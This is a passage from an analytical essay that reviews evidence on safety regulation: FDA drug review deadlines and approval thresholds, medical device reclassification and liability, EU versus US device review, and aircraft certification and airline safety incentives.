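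The higher figure depends on extrapolating from one health plan, and an FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. More importantly, nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. If the FDA would have approved it anyway a few months later, faster review caused only the deaths from those extra months of sales. The Vioxx case shows that a single mistake with a popular drug can outweigh years of gains from faster review, but it doesn't establish that the deadlines caused the mistake.

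### Do deadlines make reviews less careful?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines with other drugs from the same period. If reviewers rushed their reviews to meet a deadline, the drugs they approved just before it should have had more safety problems later.

They reported that 14 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. The FDA disputed the data. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the figures, and that a deputy director of its drug centre said most new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline.

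Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, then published a correction. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, but said the FDA's records had also missed many. In the revised data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline were withdrawn or received a black box warning, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others.

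Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so misclassifying a handful can change the result considerably. That is why both sides cared so much about a few missing warnings.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data from a longer period and more types of safety problem, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. They suggested that decisions about warnings and labels get too little attention in the last weeks of a review. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA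 economist, so both sides had reputations at stake.

The economist Lauren Cohen and colleagues provide evidence that does not depend on legal deadlines. They found that regulators approve unusually many drugs in December. That month has 15 percent of US approvals, nearly twice its share of the calendar, and 21 percent of approvals in a group of other countries and the European Union. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including deaths, even compared with drugs for the same type of disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December did not appear more novel or complicated, and firms did not seem to time their applications for review in that month.

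Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. Their data come largely from voluntary reports, like those that undercounted deaths from Vioxx, and widely used drugs attract more reports. They also could not measure how many patients benefited from earlier approval. But the pattern makes it more plausible that haste makes reviews worse. It also suggests that abolishing the legal deadlines would not end the problem, because reviewers in many countries seem to rush towards the end of the year without being told to.

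Critics also worry that an agency funded by drug firms will become too lenient. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), a report by the campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, says taxpayers fund only 35 percent of the FDA's human drugs programme. It argues that the agency is not lenient, because it has rejected a growing share of applications over the past ten years. A rising rejection rate is weak evidence either way, since firms may be submitting weaker applications.

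In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs even further, to one or two months. This could save most of a year for a standard application, but it would not shorten the five to ten years of trials. Reviewers would also have much less time to notice a problem in the data, so the dispute about deadlines matters more than it did when they had ten months.

### Approving a bad drug or rejecting a good one

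A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects without benefit, or reject one that does, which leaves them without a treatment. For a trial of a given size, reducing the risk of one mistake increases the risk of the other. Larger trials reduce both risks but take longer.

By convention, an ineffective drug should have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm and found that it depends on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few effective treatments, the best threshold is 23.9 to 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it is 1.2 to 1.5 percent, stricter than the convention.

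The pancreatic cancer case shows how the calculation works. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the expected harm from a wrong decision is

expected harm = N × (½ · a · h + ½ · r · s)

N is the number of patients. The authority approves a useless drug with probability a, causing harm h per patient, and rejects a useful one with probability r, causing harm s per patient. The halves come from assuming that the drug is equally likely to work or not.

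The numbers come from an earlier version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), which measures harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). There are 22,670 patients, h is 0.07 and s is 0.71, so missing a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group and a threshold of 27.9 percent. The following comparison is with a trial of the same size that uses the usual threshold.

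| | Threshold of 2.5% | Threshold of 27.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Chance of rejecting a useful drug | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| Expected harm from wrong approval | 20 | 221 |
| Expected harm from wrong rejection | 1,541 | 100 |
| Total expected harm | 1,561 | 321 |

The units are equivalent to deaths. The looser threshold multiplies the harm from useless drugs by eleven but reduces total harm by about 80 percent, because rejecting a useful drug harms these patients so much.

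The full model also includes harm during the trial. Patients in the trial may be taking a useless drug with side effects, and each additional patient delays a useful drug for everyone else. Waiting for more certainty leads to more deaths when a disease is both deadly and untreatable, so the best trial for pancreatic cancer is much smaller than the best trial for prostate cancer, which has about 2,400 patients in each group.

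The best threshold depends heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If only one in eleven did, the chance that a rejection deprives patients of a useful drug would be ten times smaller relative to the chance that an approval is a mistake. The best threshold for pancreatic cancer would then be the same as the model's current threshold for a disease a tenth as severe, which is below 5 percent.

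A looser threshold could reduce the share of useful drugs among those that firms submit. If a useless drug has a 28 percent chance of approval, firms gain more from testing weak candidates and have less reason to drop them early. The model takes the supply of drugs as given, so it leaves out this effect. For fatal diseases, the case for a looser threshold is still strong, though probably not for one as high as 28 percent.

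Regulators can also save time by making better use of evidence they already have. In early 2026, the FDA released draft guidance for discussion on how firms could use Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with information from before the trial. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the change and describes the formal use of such information as the methods' main advantage. A firm with sound earlier studies may need fewer new patients to reach the same level of certainty, but a firm that picks only the earlier studies that favour its drug will reach the market sooner with weaker evidence.

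### Does the drug market depend on approval?

The estimates so far assume that demand for drugs is fixed and measure how regulation changes supply. Carpenter argues, notably in the essay *Confidence Games*, that approval also creates demand. Patients and doctors usually can't tell from experience whether a drug works, because many people recover without treatment and others get worse despite a good drug. If they expect many drugs to be useless or dangerous, they will hesitate to use any. A regulator that screens out bad drugs makes people more willing to try the rest, so honest firms can sell more.

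Peltzman valued the missing drugs using the demand he observed, but people were buying from a market in which the FDA had screened new drugs for safety since 1938. Without any approval requirement, there might have been more new drugs, but buyers might have trusted each one less, as in Akerlof's used-car market, and developing a good one might have been less profitable.

Supplements complicate this argument. Americans spend tens of billions of dollars a year on them without any regulator's approval, so a market for health products can survive without it. But buyers seldom reward supplement makers for running large trials, so the makers have little reason to find out whether their products work, and few run such trials.

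Hospitals, insurers and medical journals might provide some of the assurance that the FDA provides now. Many of them already compare drugs and refuse to pay for or recommend those with weak evidence. But they rely mostly on trials that firms had to run to win approval, so their work today doesn't show how much evidence they could get from firms if the law didn't require it.

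## Medical devices released from review before sale

The FDA also reviews medical devices, and it has moved some of them to lighter review or stopped reviewing them. These changes show what happens to safety when a rule is relaxed or removed. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), the most thorough study of them, finds that reported harm from low-risk devices fell relative to similar devices after the FDA stopped reviewing them. The evidence is less reassuring for riskier devices that moved to lighter review.

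### What each class demands

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. The FDA assigns a class to each narrow type of device, so soft contact lenses for daytime wear can be in a different class from lenses that people also sleep in.

| Class | Share of device types | What the maker must usually do before sale | Average cost of FDA requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | 41% | Register its facility | Not estimated |
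| II (moderate risk) | 56% | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24 million |
| III (high risk, or too little known) | 2% | Win approval with clinical evidence | $75 million |

The costs come from a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young firms, which had some interest in making regulation look expensive.

Device review is often less demanding than drug approval. According to *From Registry to Reality*, a 2025 comment on device registries, the Institute of Medicine called for an end to the Class II route, known as 510(k), because it could not ensure safety. Even in Class III, only a minority of makers have to run randomised, blinded trials.

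### Which devices the FDA moved

Between 1988 and 2015 the FDA announced moves from Class III to Class II for 12 device types that Rogers studied, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. In 1996 and 1998 it moved about 120 types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I.

Firms found the timing of these moves hard to predict, and the timing seems to have depended more on procedure than on technology. The FDA took about ten years to announce the contact lens decision, largely because the key data were in manufacturers' confidential applications. The Class II moves followed acts of Congress. For the 1996 round, the FDA scored devices on past deaths and injuries and on expected use and benefit, but did not disclose the cutoff. For the 1998 round, it required, among other things, that a device type have no reported deaths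 in prior years.

Rogers excluded another 17 types that companies had petitioned the FDA to move from Class III. Patent filings for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that firms petitioned when they already had new products in mind.

The study uses difference-in-differences with three comparison groups:

- device types that the FDA moved only later, after the period under study
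- types that treat similar conditions at similar risk, such as extended-wear lenses for daily-wear ones
- types that the FDA never moved but that had similar numbers of patents, submissions or adverse events in the five years before

Rogers prefers the third group. Patents, market entry and reported harm followed similar trends in the affected and comparison devices in the years before a move. The method also avoids the flaw in older studies of laws that took effect at different times.

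### Results of the two kinds of move

These are the estimates against the preferred comparison group, per device type.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up 140% | Up 62%, not statistically significant |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | Up 315% | No data, since most makers no longer submit |
| New firms filing patents | Up 164% | Up 72% |
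| Reported hospitalisations | Up by 3 a year, from 0.25 | 61 to 71% lower than expected without the move |
| Reported deaths | Up by 0.9 a year, from 0.08, weak evidence | 40 to 70% lower than expected, weak evidence |
| Chance of a patent that stresses safety | Up, but not on other measures | Roughly doubled |

Rogers concludes that serious adverse events did not rise significantly after devices moved from Class III to Class II. This is true of all serious events combined, but hospitalisations rose significantly relative to the preferred comparison group. With another standard estimator, hospitalisations rose significantly relative to all three groups. When device types that never had the kind of event being measured are excluded, the rise in hospitalisations is no longer significant, but deaths and life-threatening events rise significantly.

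Firms were submitting about four times as many of these devices, so more people were probably using them, and more use leads to more reports even if each device is just as safe. Only three of the 12 types can be linked to insurance claims for particular procedures, which is too few to calculate harm per use. It therefore remains possible that lighter review made some of these devices more dangerous.

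For devices moved from Class II to Class I, the estimated fall of 1.77 hospitalisations a year per device type is relative to a comparison group. The reported count could not have fallen that far, because each type had only about 0.14 a year before the move. Reports rose for all devices because manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, the year of the first round, but they rose far less for the devices the FDA had stopped reviewing than for the comparison group.

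Reporting surged when the rule changed, which seriously complicates the finding, but three checks support it. Reports from hospitals and others outside the industry did not surge, and they also fell relative to the comparison group. For the 15 device types with usable insurance claims, dividing events by the number of procedures gives a similar or stronger result. Recalls, which are harder to hide, tracked the comparison group for about seven years and then fell to around half its level.

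The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Rogers's slides on an earlier version of the study report a 25 percent fall in severe events.

The patents help show what firms may have been doing differently. One describes a table for newborns that can be used in an MRI scanner, with a barrier and automatic checks for magnetic objects. Another describes alarms for medical gas gauges, meant to reduce the risk of explosion. The study identifies these patents by words like "safety" and "hazard", so it measures what inventors emphasised. Many patents also never become products.

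### How review can protect the maker

Rogers argues that the devices became safer because their makers lost a compliance defence. US injury claims usually rest on state law, which federal law can override, or preempt. The federal device law contains a preemption clause, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that approval of a Class III device blocks many claims against its maker, including negligence and strict liability claims.

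Class II devices once had similar protection. Before 1996, "virtually every court" blocked injury claims over them, according to a legal review that Rogers quotes. Makers of Class I devices have no approval to cite in their defence, so moving a device from Class II to Class I exposed its maker to lawsuits. Makers of devices moved from Class III to Class II largely kept that defence, at least in the earlier years.

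Suppose an alarm on a gas gauge costs the maker $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected injuries. If FDA review doesn't require the alarm, and passing review protects the maker from every lawsuit, the maker gains nothing from fitting it unless buyers will pay more. Without that protection, fitting the alarm saves the maker up to $5 million in expected damages, so the maker fits it. This argument depends on review demanding too little. If the FDA already required the alarm, removing review could not improve safety.

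### Tests of the liability explanation

If liability explains the improvement, firms with enough assets to pay damages should have improved more. Rogers divided publicly traded makers into three groups by assets. Among the largest firms, the chance of having at least one safety-related patent rose by more than 150 percent. Smaller firms responded less, and serious events involving their devices fell less. These results fit the liability explanation, but larger firms may also have had more engineers and better records of past failures.

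In a later round, in 2015, the FDA released more than 200 Class II device types from review. The makers of most of these types no longer had a compliance defence to lose. Serious events did not change significantly, nor did recalls over up to eight years. About five more new firms a year filed patents for each device type, compared with about one more after the earlier rounds. Competition or innovation alone therefore probably did not cause the earlier improvement in safety.

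The 2015 result is also the clearest evidence of the review's own effect, because liability stayed roughly constant. For these devices, review before sale seems to have added little safety beyond what buyers, courts and the remaining rules produced, and it kept some firms out of the market. The data are too noisy to rule out a modest rise in harm. Makers of Class I devices must also still register with the regulator and report serious injuries, so the result compares review with lighter regulation rather than with no regulation.

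Some of the safety gain after the 1990s rounds may be due to a court ruling rather than to the end of review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the compliance defence for Class II devices in general. The first round took place that year and the second two years later, so makers in the second round had probably lost much of their protection already. Class II devices that stayed under review lost protection too, but the comparison group also includes Class I devices, which never had the defence. The ruling alone could therefore have widened the gap between those Class I devices and the devices the FDA moved.

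Liability could also have changed what firms reported, since a maker that faces more lawsuits has a reason to avoid filing a damaging report. Rogers replies that the law requires manufacturers to report serious events and sets criminal penalties for failing to, and that reports did not fall after 2015. But liability did not change in 2015, so that round is not evidence of how firms report when liability changes. The fall in reports from outside the industry is better evidence that injuries became less common.

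Even if the explanation is right, it depends on American courts, so it may not hold in countries that cap damages or where few victims sue. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers bearing the risk can set conditions.

### Older products need less review

The effect of lighter review also depends on how long a type of device has existed. Trials before sale can reveal a lot about a new product, because nobody yet knows all the ways it can fail. Once engineers and regulators understand the failures, they can write standards to prevent them. Spinal fusion implants date from about 1953, more than 50 years before the FDA announced their move to lighter review in 2007. Vascular embolisation devices, which block blood vessels, had existed for only about 27 years when the FDA announced theirs.

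Rogers tested the effect of age by estimating how the share of reports that were serious changed for each device type and relating this change to the type's age. For moves from Class III to Class II, the estimated effect on safety turns from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years. Each additional decade of age lowers the serious share by about five percentage points. The share would therefore be about five points higher than without the move for a type that moved at 20 years, and about five points lower for one that moved at 40. For moves from Class II to Class I, the turning point is about 63 years.

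More than 80 percent of current Class III device types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of Class II types are over 63. Rogers treats these older types as candidates for lighter review, but the two ages are too uncertain to serve as cutoffs. The 30-year figure comes from a straight line fitted to 25 device types. Many of the introduction dates came from an AI model and matched hand-checked dates only fairly well. When harm is measured differently, its link with age is only marginally significant for moves out of Class III and not significant for moves out of Class II. The FDA also chose devices it considered suitable for lighter rules, so an old device that it kept in Class III may have stayed there for good reason. The study included no life-sustaining devices.

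The finding about new products bears on the Breakthrough Devices Program, which Congress created in 2016 to speed up access to innovative devices. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, reports that almost 1,200 products had entered the program by August 2025 and that the FDA had authorised at least 160 of them. The FDA can ask for less clinical evidence before these devices are sold and let firms finish studies afterwards. Johnson expects many of the higher-risk devices to remain protected from lawsuits, and argues that faster review should not come with that protection. The reclassification study supports this concern, since it found safety gains mainly for mature products whose makers became more exposed to lawsuits.

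### Stents in Europe and the United States

Comparing Europe with the United States shows what stricter review can add for newer, riskier devices. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify devices, and makers of the highest-risk devices traditionally had to show safety and basic performance. The FDA also requires evidence that such devices are effective, often from large randomised trials.

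Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. Their data cover monthly stent prices and use at 372 American and 416 European hospitals from 2004 to 2013.

| | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Products with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
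| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |

Stents sold in both the EU and the United States reached the United States an average of 10 months later. Most stents sold in the EU never reached the US market.

Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued the extra evidence by looking at stents already on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. As results came in, European hospitals used these stents more, and their use became steadier. Use of stents without such trials showed neither change. The stents in trials were better on average from the start, but doctors seemed about equally uncertain about both groups at first, so the difference probably reflects what doctors learned from the trials.

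They then built a model that weighs this information against delayed access and the cost of trials, which they put at $1.6 million a month. In the model, the best policy requires trials 16 to 17 months longer than the EU did, which is close to American practice. If the EU had no American evidence to draw on, lengthening its trials by this much would raise the total benefit to patients and firms by about 4 to 6 percent. Firms would not run enough trials voluntarily, because the cost often exceeds their own gain. The EU could require less partly because European doctors learned from American trials. If the FDA had required no more than the EU did, the benefit in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 percent.

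These results are compatible with those on older devices. In the stent model, the gain from longer trials would nearly vanish if doctors were half as uncertain about the quality of new products. But Grennan and Town compare two levels of evidence on effectiveness, and both systems already tested for basic safety, so the study can't show what would happen without any safety review.

### Safety alerts for devices approved first in Europe

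Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 approved first in Europe, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of the 77 approved first in the United States. After adjustment for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the rate for devices approved first in Europe was 2.9 times as high, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 6.2.

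The order of approval may not have caused the whole difference. The European group includes 103 devices that the FDA had not approved at all, and firms may have taken their least proven products to Europe first. Devices approved first in the United States may have reached Europe only after American doctors had found their early faults. Alerts also vary in seriousness, and an alert can mean that a regulator is watching closely.

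The approval gap between the EU and the US was largest for the most demanding reviews. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, among devices approved in both places, the median gap was one month for those on the 510(k) route and 36 months for those that needed a full new approval. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found gaps of three to seven years in a sample of new heart devices. Counts of safety alerts do not include the benefits patients miss while they wait for a device.

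The EU has since introduced a regulation, in force since May 2021, that requires more rigorous monitoring after sale (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*). Under the old rules, Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned almost nothing measurable about stents from using them, partly because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. In their model, if monitoring after sale taught doctors as much as trials do and cost nothing extra, regulators could drop the additional trials and raise the total benefit by up to 18 percent.

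## Aircraft certification and airlines' own reasons to avoid crashes

A new airliner, like a new drug, needs a regulator's approval before anyone can use it commercially, but the aircraft maker's own employees do much of the checking. Crashes are rare and widely reported, so airlines and aircraft makers might seem to have unusually strong market incentives to prevent them.

### How a new aircraft gets approved

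In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built to it. To get a type certificate, the maker first agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how to show that the design meets them, then submits analyses and test results. Boeing's programme for the 737 MAX 10 included nearly 1,000 test flights and 1,000 hours of ground testing, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

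Aircraft certification includes a safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways each system could fail and rate how bad each failure would be. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Rating of the failure | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that relies on one such sensor meets the limit for a major failure but not for a catastrophic one. If the system goes wrong only when two independent sensors fail in the same hour, the chance of that is 1 in 10 billion per hour. In a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, the one-sensor system would fail about 30 times a year, and the two-sensor system less than once in 3,000 years. A maker that underestimates how severe a failure would be can therefore satisfy the rules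 with a dangerous design.

A maker that modifies an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate. The newest rules then apply mainly to the parts that change, and the FAA can grant exceptions. This saves money and keeps proven components in use, but it also gives the maker an incentive to keep extending an old design.

### Why makers check their own aircraft

Under delegated certification, the maker's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. At the time of the MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company, representing the agency.

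Regulators delegate some checks to the manufacturer because its engineers know the design best, and because checking everything directly would take a far larger agency. Delegation also lets government inspectors concentrate on new or risky features. But an employee who reports a problem may delay a product that their employer's profits depend on.

### What a crash costs an airline

Investors mark down an airline's shares only slightly after a fatal crash. Rose (1991) reviewed the main studies in *Fear of Flying?* and converted their results to 1990 dollars.

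| Study and type of crash | Number of crashes | Average fall in share price | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman, passengers on board | 62 | 1.3% in one day, 1.5% in two | $12 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney, pilot error | 34 | 1.6% in one day, 2.3% in two | $22 million to $31 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney, airline not at fault | 22 | About half as large, very uncertain | Not clearly above zero |

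Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney concluded in 1989 that the market penalises airlines only for crashes they cause. That would be an efficient incentive, but Rose points out that the difference between their at-fault and not-at-fault groups is not statistically significant.

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) judged the losses small compared with the total social cost of a crash. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at $2 million, the deaths alone cost society $200 million, more than six times the largest loss in the table. Insurance explains much of the gap, because it covers the aircraft and the victims' claims. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that higher premiums after a crash cost the airline about $10 million in total, a third to a half of the fall in its value.

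Passengers also seem to forget quickly. Before 1978, when the government controlled fares and routes, Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no effect of a crash on demand. In 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airline involved lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months. That implies more than $100 million in lost revenue, far more than the fall in share value. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be much smaller.

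Scheraga and Ornstein argue in *Market forces and airline safety* that these share-price movements give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. They attribute the movements to investors who treat airline shares as short-term investments.

A small reaction to a crash does not prove that reputation is a weak incentive, however. Even a careful airline can have a crash, so passengers may learn little from one crash about how careful the airline is. Rose notes that passengers might still desert an airline that let its standards slip, and that fear of losing them might stop airlines from doing so. The studies can't distinguish this possibility from a market in which passengers give little thought to safety.

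### What a crash costs an aircraft maker

In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Shares in its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell about 10 percent in four days, a loss of roughly $100 million, and about another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Andrew Chalk presented this in a 1986 study as evidence that market forces can compel makers to invest in safety.

That is hard to establish because the FAA contributed to these losses. The grounding meant McDonnell Douglas might have to redesign the aircraft before it could sell any more. American Airlines, which had operated the aircraft that crashed, lost 5.3 percent of its value when the FAA announced the grounding. Other airlines with DC-10s lost 2.9 percent, while airlines without them were unaffected. Passengers reacted much less. A study comparing 18 routes in the six months before and after the crash found no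 systematic shift away from DC-10s.

Ten years later another DC-10 crashed, at Sioux City, and early reports blamed the design of its hydraulics. The FAA did not ground the fleet this time, and McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the market. In the first two weeks after the crash, one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 on 14 routes avoided it. Bookings were back to within 10 percent of normal by the end of the eighth week.

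In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) later found that makers lost an average of $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and argued that regulators and lawsuits do not explain all of the loss. But the 1979 crash probably accounts for much of that average, since losses for Boeing and Lockheed were not statistically significant. Airlines are expert buyers, so their purchasing decisions could push makers to build safer aircraft even if passengers ignored the type of aircraft, but these studies provide little evidence of a strong effect.

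### Profits and competition

In a 1990 study of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that an airline's profits affected its accident rate. When an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its accident rate the following year was about 5 percent lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15 percent lower. The link seemed strongest for small and mid-sized airlines and may not exist for the largest. Safety rules therefore do not fully determine how safe airlines are. Airlines have some freedom to vary safety above the legal minimum, or to fall below it undetected, and they seem to reduce safety when they are short of money.

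That finding made the 1978 deregulation look risky. Congress let airlines choose their own fares and routes, which brought in new competitors and reduced profits. Moses and Savage describe a popular belief in the 1980s that competition was leading airlines to spend less on safety.

The accident figures don't support that belief. Accidents per million departures at the established airlines fell by 54 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and those that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to their earlier downward trend. One study of engine records found that airlines waited longer between maintenance visits, but their engines were no more likely to shut down in flight.

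Whether flying became safer after deregulation depends on the years compared. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. But an analysis published by the Flight Safety Foundation found no clear trend in risk on established airlines between 1975 and 1989, after two decades of rapid improvement. Deregulation therefore did no obvious harm to safety, but there is little reason to credit it with the lower risk in 1979–86.

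New airlines had a risk of 1 in 870,000, compared with 1 in 11.8 million at established ones. The figure for new airlines comes from three fatal accidents among 19 small airlines, and most studies found that new airlines had no more accidents overall. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force throughout, so the episode shows that competition is compatible with safety under those rules but doesn't show that airlines would be safe without them.

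Airline deregulation may have reduced road deaths by lowering fares, because some people flew instead of driving. One study estimated that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose considers that implausibly high, but calculates that even a fifth of the effect would save more than 300 lives a year, which is more than the number of US airline passengers who died in any of the preceding ten years. A safety rule that raises fares can have the opposite effect by leading some people to drive instead of fly.

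### Tighter rules for commuter airlines

Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, were more dangerous than the large jet airlines. In the late 1970s the FAA tightened their rules on pilot qualifications, training and maintenance, and for the first time listed the minimum equipment for their flights. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Rose calls the apparent effect dramatic, partly because most of the fall was in the kinds of accidents that the new rules addressed.

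Jet airlines did not face these new rules, yet their passengers' risk fell by about two thirds over nearly the same period. The risk measures differ slightly, but a simple difference-in-differences calculation would attribute none of the commuter airlines' improvement to the rules. The rules may still have helped if commuter airlines would otherwise have improved more slowly than jet airlines, which is plausible but untested.

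Commuter airlines in the Allegheny system, later USAir, had already matched the jet airlines' safety record over the 1970s. Allegheny's own reputation was at stake, so it had reason to demand more of its partners than the law required. Easier routes or better aircraft may explain part of the commuter airlines' record, but it suggests that a large company's reputation can raise standards among its smaller suppliers.

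### Ground-proximity warning

Crews used to fly working airliners into mountains or the ground surprisingly often because they had lost track of their height or position. In the late 1960s, engineers developed a device that warns pilots when the ground is getting dangerously close. A few airlines had begun to fit it when a TWA jet hit a ridge near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Within weeks, the FAA required the device on large airliners and gave airlines about a year to install it.

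Worldwide, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the device appeared and about two a year by the mid-1970s. In the United States they became very rare. The rule probably made installation much faster, since most airlines had not acted and the deadline was short. But air traffic controllers also got an automatic low-altitude alert in the same decade, and the FAA clarified the approach instructions that had confused the TWA crew. The fall in crashes therefore can't be credited entirely to the device, still less to the mandate.

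The next version of the device compares the aircraft's position with a digital map, so it can warn of a mountain much earlier. American Airlines began installing it after one of its jets hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, killing 159 people. Other large airlines followed before the FAA required the device in 2000, with a deadline of 2005 for existing aircraft. For those airlines, the second rule at most sped up installation. It probably added more safety at smaller operators, which had less money and less public reputation to lose.

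### When certification keeps safety equipment out

Certification can also prevent people from buying safety equipment. An angle-of-attack indicator shows how close a wing is to stalling, a common cause of small-aircraft crashes. For years, installing one in a certified small aircraft could require costly approval for the device and its installation. Owners of amateur-built aircraft, which need no type certificate, could buy one without that approval.

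The FAA simplified approval of these indicators in 2014. In 2016 it let owners of some certified aircraft install an electronic flight display made for the amateur-built market, and in 2017 it replaced many detailed design rules for small aircraft with performance requirements. Owners bought cheaper equipment once they could, which suggests the earlier rules had been holding back demand. It is uncertain how many crashes this prevented, since pilots' training and habits were changing too.

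Amateur-built aircraft give a rough idea of what certification adds. In 2011, they made up nearly 10 percent of the US general aviation fleet, which excludes airlines and the military, but had about 15 percent of its accidents and 21 percent of its fatal ones, according to a 2012 study by the National Transportation Safety Board. They also fly fewer hours than the average small aircraft, so the gap per flight hour is wider.

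Several differences confound the comparison. People fly amateur-built aircraft mostly for pleasure, while the certified fleet includes business flights and supervised training. Pilots of amateur-built aircraft had at least as much total experience as other pilots on similar flights, but often little in the particular aircraft they were flying. More than half of the amateur-built aircraft in the 2011 accidents had been bought second-hand, and some crashed on the new owner's first flight. Engine failures were much more common in amateur-built aircraft, and certification should reduce that kind of problem. It probably explains part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

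### When aircraft makers stopped being liable

Owners and pilots strongly influence the safety of small aircraft, and a 1994 law made it possible to measure how they respond to liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act protected makers from most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Lawsuits had driven Cessna out of the small-aircraft market, and it resumed production soon after the law passed.

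Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to separate the behaviour of owners from that of makers. A maker cannot redesign an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly it. Owners who can no longer sue have more to lose from a crash.

An earlier version, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008), followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It compared older with younger aircraft before and after 1994, accounting for model, year of manufacture and the normal effects of ageing. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 percent, from a base of 0.74 percent. The fall was almost the same for aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed. Rerunning the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987 showed no effect, as it should. The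 published version estimates a fall of 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

The 2008 version also found that owners flew the affected aircraft much less at night and retired them sooner. People in them seemed more likely to wear seat belts, and pilots seemed more likely to file flight plans. The evidence on night flying is weak, because the survey covered only two years after the law took effect and reported averages for each model. The accident estimates are per aircraft, so they count an aircraft that stays on the ground as a safety gain. Part of the improvement therefore comes from less flying, though the estimated fall in total hours was small and uncertain.

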